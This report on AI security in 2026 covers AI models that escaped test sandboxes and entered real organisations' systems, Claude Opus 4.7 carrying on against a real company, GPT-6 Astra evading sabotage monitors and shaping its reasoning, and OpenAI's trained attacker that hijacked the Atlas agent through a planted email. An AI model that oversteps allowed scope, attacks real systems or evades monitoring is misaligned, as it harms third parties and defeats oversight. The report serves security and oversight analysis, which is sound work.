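JFrog released a fix for all its customers. It updated its cloud service itself, but customers who run Artifactory on their own machines, including OpenAI, had to install version 7.161. JFrog says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", and calls that speed the new standard.

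JFrog doesn't say which event it means. If it was the crash of 4 July, the patched system still contained the flaw that the models used on 8 July. If it was the alert of 19 July, the figure leaves out the previous two weeks. Fast patching is useful once somebody knows about a flaw, but for most of this incident no person knew about the flaw the models had found. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that research environment, which is a stronger measure than any patch.

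### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then began searching the records of its own tests, and on 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It announced the incidents on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

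Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had built the environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the internet connection open, so these models didn't need to break out. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. When the models found real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed in its first search because it overlooked a set of records. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but after further experiments it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence around them in a biased way. Its checks before release had not shown that the models could misbehave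 this severely.

Weak security and the models' behaviour can both explain the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened in a properly sealed environment. But seals fail, and what happens then depends on the model. One research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. In later reruns from the same point, the research model usually carried on too, so Anthropic thinks the model may have stopped by chance.

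#### Conditions for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside evaluations of unreleased models as well as its own. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company says that outside evaluations have resumed under a set of practices. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

- Run the tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
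- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution.
- Tell the model what is out of bounds as an instruction ("you should not access the internet"), not as a claim about its surroundings.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

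Under the second condition, the model under test tries to break out of its own sandbox. This has an advantage over human testing, because the search for weaknesses is as capable as the model that the sandbox has to contain. But the model might hold back during the trial, so a failed escape doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure.

The list works only if the testers follow it. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the faulty environments were closed. A written commitment wouldn't have corrected that belief, but a connection test run by someone who hadn't built the environment probably would have. The rule also allows exceptions, since some evaluations need the internet. In a separate incident that UK AISI reported on 4 August, a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it access.

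Stricter conditions make independent testing harder. Anthropic lost a source of evidence about its unreleased models while the outside evaluations were suspended, and small testing groups may struggle to pay for a second sandbox and live monitoring. The conditions are still reasonable, because the organisations harmed when a test goes wrong aren't involved in it and haven't agreed to the risk.

### From the July incident to the release of Astra

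In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "Critical" is the level above "High", which ChatGPT Agent received for biology. At Critical, safeguards must also cover development inside the company. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

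Under the framework's April 2025 version, everyone involved in judging whether the safeguards are sufficient works for OpenAI or sits on its board. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

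| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step |
|---|---|
| 20–25 July | Blocks ExploitGym and shuts down the research model behind the break-in |
| After the incident | Pauses some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and pauses work on it that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
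| 28 August | Restarts a large training run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Judges Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra with advanced cyber functions restricted |

The run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so customers weren't waiting for it. The release depended on safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI says it delayed parts of both development and release, but it hasn't given the dates it originally planned, so outsiders can't work out how long the delay was.

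#### What changed in the test environment

OpenAI's new design assumes that some part of it will fail. High-risk code written by a model must run in a virtual machine. The sandbox and the wider cluster of machines have independent network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed models can still reach, which most directly addresses the July weakness. Software now monitors the reasoning and actions of every Astra model that uses tools, including during training. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

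OpenAI had relied on a sandbox that it validated before the tests began. It is now building tools that use its own models to continuously attack the workload and network boundaries. The company argues that a single validation isn't enough, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to open a gap.

Astra's results show why one barrier isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model had to defeat 22 pieces of software like those in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against one. OpenAI says its security doesn't rest on any of these components alone. The figures suggest a limit to continuous testing, since using Sol as the attacker would have found little of what Astra could find. Each new model therefore needs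 to attack the boundaries before anyone relies on them to contain it.

#### Was the rating late?

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts saw the July incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical. They had a good argument, since the models had found and combined unknown flaws in working systems without human direction. OpenAI could reply that the definition requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and that one break-in after an enormous amount of computing isn't the same. It had rated Sol High, and it calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical.

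The framework requires stronger safeguards during development once a model is rated Critical, so they would have been required before the July tests if OpenAI had rated the research model Critical in June. But OpenAI was using those tests to find out how capable the model was. A developer therefore has to secure the test environment for the capability a test might reveal, which may be higher than any it has measured so far.

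### The evidence for release

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, customers got a version of Astra that could do defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for security work.

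OpenAI's main figure for protection against misuse is the refusal rate in its cyber jailbreak tests, which was 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol. The share of attacks that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try more than once, and if ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol.

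That calculation is too pessimistic about the finished product, because these tests leave out the filters around the model and the staff who ban abusive accounts. The comparison with Sol, however, may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI generated the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests with attacker models instructed to beat earlier models, so an earlier model's high failure rate is partly a result of how the tests were made. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the test.

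OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident. The company gave the models ExploitGym's hardest tasks and planted a tempting target outside the one they were assigned. External groups ran some of the other comparisons.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses cyber jailbreak requests | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacks the planted target | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
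| Obeys planted instructions within 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Solves real-world hacking challenges | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Astra is safer than its predecessor in the first four rows and more dangerous in the last. To decide on a release, OpenAI had to judge whether the safeguards had improved more than the capability had, and no formula can combine these numbers.

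OpenAI also says, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards in place for customers in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The models that escaped were running without them. This is a fair argument for release, since a model with safeguards may well be safer in customers' hands than the same model tested without them. However, the evidence comes from reconstructions, and attackers will try to get around the safeguards.

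### When the developer judges its own case

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Its standard requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It published the 91.5% figure but no pass mark, so readers can't tell whether 85% would have stopped the launch. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on the same day it announced that the safeguards were sufficient.

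The outside evidence gives no sign that OpenAI rated Astra's capability too low. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the hardest challenges. On these results alone, a developer could have argued for a lower rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra more help, including up to 64 assisting agents, and it broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The browser version they tested lacked some of the usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

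Outside tests of Astra's behaviour were less reassuring. UK AISI simulated difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident, as had happened with Anthropic's models. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. This strongly supports Anthropic's rule about stating limits as instructions. But even a 0.4% rate would mean about 400 such runs in 100,000, so a test environment still has to contain a model that disobeys.

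Astra often suspected that UK AISI's environment was simulated, and might behave better in a real one. The same doubt applies to tests in which it behaved well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it think, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

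The July incident led OpenAI to rely more on monitoring, and Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI asked both models to control the style or content of their written reasoning. In passages of similar length, Astra succeeded 61% of the time and Sol 16%. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems secretly, it sometimes avoided triggering the alert that calls the security team. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

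OpenAI answers that the model's own good behaviour is the main protection and that monitoring is only a second layer. It also points out that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when instructed to, and that a specialised monitor with the full record of a model's actions caught nearly all the sabotage. These are good reasons to think that Astra was unlikely to cause another incident like July's, but weaker reasons to think that OpenAI would notice if it did.

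OpenAI deserves credit for publishing much of the evidence against its own decision. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure on the company in July to explain the incident, and OpenAI published a detailed report in August. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate the findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises the launch announcement for leaving out unfavourable outside findings that were in the system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor but doesn't mention UK AISI's results.

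Time was also short, as OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out Critical capability. UK AISI couldn't complete its tests of how Astra might evade monitors while working on long tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests didn't establish that the model was reliable. OpenAI had already shown it was willing to hold back a training run, so it could have set its pass marks in August and waited for UK AISI to finish.

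## AI models as security testers, and the backlog of unpatched flaws

A model that can break out of a browser's sandbox, as GPT-6 Astra did, can also help the browser's developers find flaws to repair. Software companies used AI models this way throughout 2026, and the models found flaws far faster than people could check and fix them. A developer that tests its serving stack with such a model should expect to find more flaws than it can fix before launch.

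### How a model searches for flaws

A language model can read the source code, unlike a vulnerability scanner. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*, Anthropic's tool traces how data moves between files and how components interact. In an inference engine, a model might follow a customer's image from the interface to the decoder and find that one function uses the size stated in the file without checking it. The model then writes and runs a test of the hypothesis that a false size could corrupt memory. If the program crashes as predicted, the model reports the flaw with steps to reproduce it, an estimate of its severity and a proposed patch. Otherwise, it revises or drops the hypothesis.

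Reading the code can reveal flaws that fuzzing misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video software behind the vLLM chain. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, presumably because they never supplied the values that made it fail.

People still make several decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a free tool from the Dutch security firm Hadrian that divides the search among several agents. Some map the places where outside data enters a program, another turns these into attack scenarios, and specialist agents try to prove or reject each scenario. A separate agent then decides which proven cases count as findings. A person approves every move to the next stage. In Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a person must also approve each patch.

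Deciding whether a real bug is a security flaw is harder to automate. A crash that only an administrator can cause may not matter, but to judge that, the model has to know whom the project's developers trust. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that Anthropic admits its models can misunderstand such assumptions about trust and overstate a bug's severity.

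### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release. The partners build or maintain widely used software, and Anthropic wanted them to fix it before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, including many that its own systems depend on.

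Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model, though some of the increase may have come from searching longer or changing its method. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details.

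Outsiders can't check the partners' totals, but they can follow the open-source work through the running totals that Anthropic (2026) publishes on a dashboard. A suspected flaw goes to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes details. Some maintainers ask for findings without this review.

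| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Some of the flaws affect software that model developers may run. A flaw in runc, which starts containers, lets a malicious image write to the host's files. Another in Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, lets a program inside one corrupt the host's memory. Virtual machines, which Wiz recommends as the stronger barrier, therefore need testing and patching too.

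### The dispute over the fixes

On 9 November, VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical count based on Anthropic's ledger. The ledger is a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) divides the remaining 5,276 into 217 marked fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 not yet reported.

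Anthropic counts 629 fixed flaws, but only 217 of them have the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The claim that fixes have stalled is therefore probably wrong. The backlog is still large, since maintainers have patched only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

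The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger mostly show that Claude models found the same bugs repeatedly. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and counts entries that repeat an issue already known elsewhere as withdrawn. VulnCheck therefore also seems to have misread the duplicates as evidence that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. Maintainers still lost time to the duplicates, because Anthropic reported many of them before it noticed the repetition.

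VulnCheck has better evidence for its concern about delay. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, have also seen researchers independently rediscover flaws that AI tools had found.

VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two. It takes this as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers. But a successful programme would also produce a low rate, since maintainers often fix these flaws before the details become public.

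#### How many findings are real

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the findings the outside firms reviewed were real. The firms reviewed only about 17% of all candidates and prioritized the most serious ones, so the rate may not apply to the rest. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Maintainers and penetration testers can judge AI-reported flaws very differently. Daniel Stenberg's curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic, according to VulnCheck. It decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity ones, with nine still to assess. In a separate check of 97 serious findings from Anthropic's newer scanner, penetration testers rejected only one as invalid, though 11 others repeated known issues or other findings. The testers mainly checked whether each bug was real,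 while maintainers also have to decide whether it matters in their project. Curl is a single, heavily examined program, so its share of valid reports may be unusually low. An engineer at OpenSSL, which makes encryption software, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

Severity ratings are less reliable. Where the ledger had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Ratings like Claude's would hardly help a developer decide which flaws to fix first, because so many are high or critical.

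### Why fixes lag

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and open-source maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports was a weaker explanation by November, although Anthropic had added more than half of the unfixed reports to its ledger after early September.

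A shortage of people is the strongest explanation for the backlog. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it reviewed about 6,000 findings in six months, or roughly 1,000 a month. Its models were adding almost 6,000 candidates a month that autumn. Even if they stopped, reviewing the backlog at roughly 1,000 a month would take more than two years. Anthropic is also holding back confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

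Maintainers face the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's security team went from receiving about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws.

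Since October, Anthropic has offered a free scanner that sends findings to maintainers who ask for them, without human review or a fixed deadline for disclosure. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic, but maintainers must then check the findings themselves, with less money and fewer staff. Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme gives the checking to paid researchers instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits check findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. In the first week they raised 51 issues with 19 projects, and the projects fixed 19 of those issues. That rate is promising, but the numbers are small and the projects had chosen to take part.

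Companies repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security's release, customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A model developer can therefore expect to fix many of the flaws found in its own interface code before a launch. Flaws in vLLM or another third-party inference engine will usually take longer to fix, and a developer that patches its own copy has to reapply the patch at each upgrade.

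### Choosing among 500 findings

Glasswing accounts for only a small share of the new flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by a different count. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including organisations clearing old backlogs and closer examination of neglected open-source projects.

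VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of these flaws, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), and it added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones during the year. A developer with 500 findings two weeks before a launch, and five engineers who can each fix one per working day, could fix 50. If the 1.4% rate applied, attackers would eventually use about seven of the 500, and fixing 50 at random would stop fewer than one of those on average.

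Ranking by likelihood of exploitation would do much better. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which put the Terrarium flaw at 0.22%, estimates this likelihood for published flaws. If each of the seven had, optimistically, an 80% chance of appearing in the top 50, the engineers would fix five or six of them on average. But the chance of missing at least one would be 79% (1 − 0.8⁷), and one may be enough for a breach. To bring that chance below 10%, each dangerous flaw would need a more than 98% chance of appearing in the top 50.

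The figure of seven is rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number of published flaws but not the number exploited. A list of exploited flaws also includes old ones that attackers have only recently started to use. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports 283 additions this year to CISA's stricter list, about three for every 1,000 new flaws, which would mean one or two in 500. An internet-facing AI service may well attract more attacks than average software, so neither rate is a safe estimate for a serving stack.

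Predictions are weakest for new flaws because there is little evidence about them yet. In November, attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH that let strangers log in to accounts that shouldn't accept a password. It mainly affected Alpine Linux, a small operating system common in container images, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. A launch team that ranked its findings a week earlier could not have included it. VulnCheck recorded an attack on another product 1 hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in the US database. Flaws in code that only the developer uses usually have no CVE, so the prediction system gives them no estimate.

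Attackers' interests also change. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw attackers searching for AI companies' access keys in May 2026. By November its decoy servers had recorded 1,756 attempts, most of them for OpenAI or Anthropic keys. Medium-severity flaws made up only 6% of the flaws that attackers used to steal credentials of all kinds, but accounted for 23% of the recorded attempts. A flaw that lets an outsider read one file may have a severity score of only 5.3, even if that file contains a key that gives access to everything else.

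A targeted attack may never appear in these statistics, because someone who wants a particular developer's weights needs to exploit a flaw only once and has good reason to keep it secret. A ranking by likelihood also ignores the size of the harm, so it would put a probable short outage ahead of an improbable theft of the weights.

The engineers should therefore start with any finding that could help a stranger reach the weights or other customers' data, alone or combined with other flaws. They should then fix flaws that attackers are already using and those on machines exposed to the internet, which CISA has told organisations to prioritise since June. They can reasonably rank the rest by likelihood. Removing a feature or closing a port is often the quickest protection against the 450 that remain, and can deal with dozens of findings at once. The team should also keep some engineers free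 to handle any flaw that becomes public during launch week.

### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

Finding and fixing flaws is simpler when one company controls both the product and the model inside it. OpenAI's Atlas browser includes an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to hijack this agent in order to find weaknesses before outsiders did.

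The attacking model first writes text to plant, for example in an email. It sends the text to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to study where the attack failed, then rewrites the text and tries again, several times if necessary, before choosing a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. An attack may take dozens of steps, so the attacker would learn little from a bare success or failure at the end, and the simulator's record gives it more to learn from. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning.

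In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

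OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model to resist a newly discovered class of attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users. But retraining only makes an attack less likely to succeed, and OpenAI expects hijacking will probably never be fully solved. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need.

OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became. CAISI's tests showed that resistance to known attacks may not carry over to new ones, so the best measure would come from an attacker that played no part in the training. A release gate could cap that attacker's success rate over a fixed number of attempts, with a lower cap for agents that can send money or email.

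### Little evidence about developers' own serving stacks

Model developers are well placed to test their own serving stacks this way because they have the strongest models first. Anthropic says it uses Claude to review its own code and has found it "extremely effective", but gives no figures. It has also promised to scan any new open-source package it adopts. According to TechInformed, Amazon and Microsoft use AI agents internally to find and fix flaws. OpenAI is also using its models to look for flaws in its own test environments.

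None of these accounts describes an AI-run test of the software that would serve a new model and reports its scope, how many flaws it found and how many were still open at launch. OpenAI's account of its work with outside assessors covers models' capabilities and safeguards but doesn't mention tests of its serving software. Developers may well run such tests privately, and they have reason to keep the details secret while flaws remain open. But Mozilla published the number of flaws it had fixed in Firefox without helping attackers, and a model developer could do the same.

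Smaller developers can now get some of the same help. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers can have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and receive its findings, but can't use the model directly. A developer that runs such a model itself has to confine it as carefully as any other model under test, because the developer is giving a model that can attack systems the source code of those that hold its weights.

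## Security testing in the EU Code of Practice and California's law

Model developers publish little about tests of their own serving software, but the largest now have legal duties to describe how they protect their models. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) both address the theft of model weights, but neither requires a penetration test before release. The EU rules are more detailed, while California's law makes a developer's own promises legally binding.

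### Who the EU rules cover

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of expecting that it will, which may be before training ends.

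Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it. Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to make such duties concrete, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

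Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, though. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Soares (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta had not signed.

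The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the powers its AI Office has had since 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office prefers to settle questions through technical discussions and uses these powers only when discussion isn't enough.

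The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set, on security, went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, which quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the office asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they guard their buildings and machines, and what they do with outside evaluators' recommendations. Answers to the last question could reveal whether a developer commissions tests and ignores the results. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

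### The attacker a developer must plan for

Under Commitment 6, the chapter's main security commitment, each signatory writes a Security Goal that names the attackers its protections should stop, including insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define the latter as non-state groups roughly comparable to "ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target.

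A typical penetration test involves far less work than the attack the Code describes. If "several months" means four, the Code's ten attackers have about 800 working days between them, while three testers with two weeks have 30. If those testers find no way in, that is only weak evidence that the developer could withstand the Code's attackers. The developer can partly make up for the difference by letting testers start inside its network.

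AI models have in practice widened this definition and the one for ASL-3, because a team of three using a strong hacking model might now be "roughly comparable" to ten professionals.

The EU Code of Practice doesn't name state hackers among the threats a signatory's security goal must cover. The goal must include "other expected threat actors", so the signatory first has to judge whether it expects a state to attack.

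The Code covers insiders more broadly than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which leaves out employees with access to systems that process the weights. The Code counts as insiders senior managers, researchers, industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. Anthropic has signed the Code, so meeting ASL-3 alone does not appear to be enough to comply for the models that the chapter covers.

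The Code's Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model with publicly available weights. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little, since anyone can download a better model. But a model can be weaker overall and stronger at one dangerous task, and the Code has no method for comparing two such models. As open models improve, the exemption will also cover models that were once at the frontier. A developer might then have no duty under this commitment to keep testing servers that still hold customers' conversations.

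### The measures, item by item

Appendix 4 of the chapter lists security measures that signatories must either adopt or replace with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. The general measures are ordinary good practice, such as strong login checks, filters for suspicious email, rules on portable drives, and regular updates and patches.

The next group protects unreleased weights. Commitment 6 applies until a developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so "unreleased" presumably includes the weights of a hosted model that customers already use. The table's left column summarises the Code's measures, and the right column suggests how a tester could check each one.

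| Measure in the Code | A possible test |
|---|---|
| A registry of every device and location that stores weights | Search the network for copies missing from the registry |
| Alerts when someone copies weights to a device that the developer doesn't manage | Copy a dummy file of the same size and time the alert |
| Encryption in storage and in transit | Look for unencrypted copies in backups and transfers |
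| Decryption only into temporary memory | Search the disks after an engine has stopped |
| Confidential computing, where appropriate | Try to read the weights as an administrator of the host |
| Restricted access to data centres, with inspections | Try to enter without permission |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data from a machine's administrators while the processor is using that data. It would help with Oliver Habryka's objection that staff at cloud companies could take Claude's weights from memory. The Code requires it only "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that it doesn't suit a particular service.

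Other measures protect the interfaces to the weights, meaning the software and accounts that can reach them. The developer must authorise only the people and programs that need access, require more than a password, and review the access list at least every six months. It must also restrict how fast data can leave through these interfaces, as Anthropic does, and limit the number of people who can bypass them.

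The developer must also review the code of every interface for vulnerabilities and data leaks. An inference engine has access to the weights, so this is the closest the Code comes to requiring a test of the serving stack. A security team can do a thorough review, or the developer can rely on automated reviews alone if they match the highest standard it uses for other sensitive code. The Code sets no interval for repeating the review, although engines such as vLLM change every few weeks. An automated review would probably find the pickle flaws in vLLM and SGLang, but it might well miss the failures that GRIEF found, which appeared only when several requests arrived together.

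To guard against insiders, signatories check the backgrounds of employees and contractors with access to the weights, train staff to recognise and report threats, and look for tampering in training data. They must also run models in sandboxes to stop the models from copying out their own weights. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before its models escaped in July 2026. The Code doesn't specifically require signatories to test the sandbox by attacking it, though they could include it in their wider attack tests.

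#### Security assurance

The last group of measures, called security assurance, should show whether the others work. It includes:

- regular outside security reviews, if the company's own expertise is inadequate
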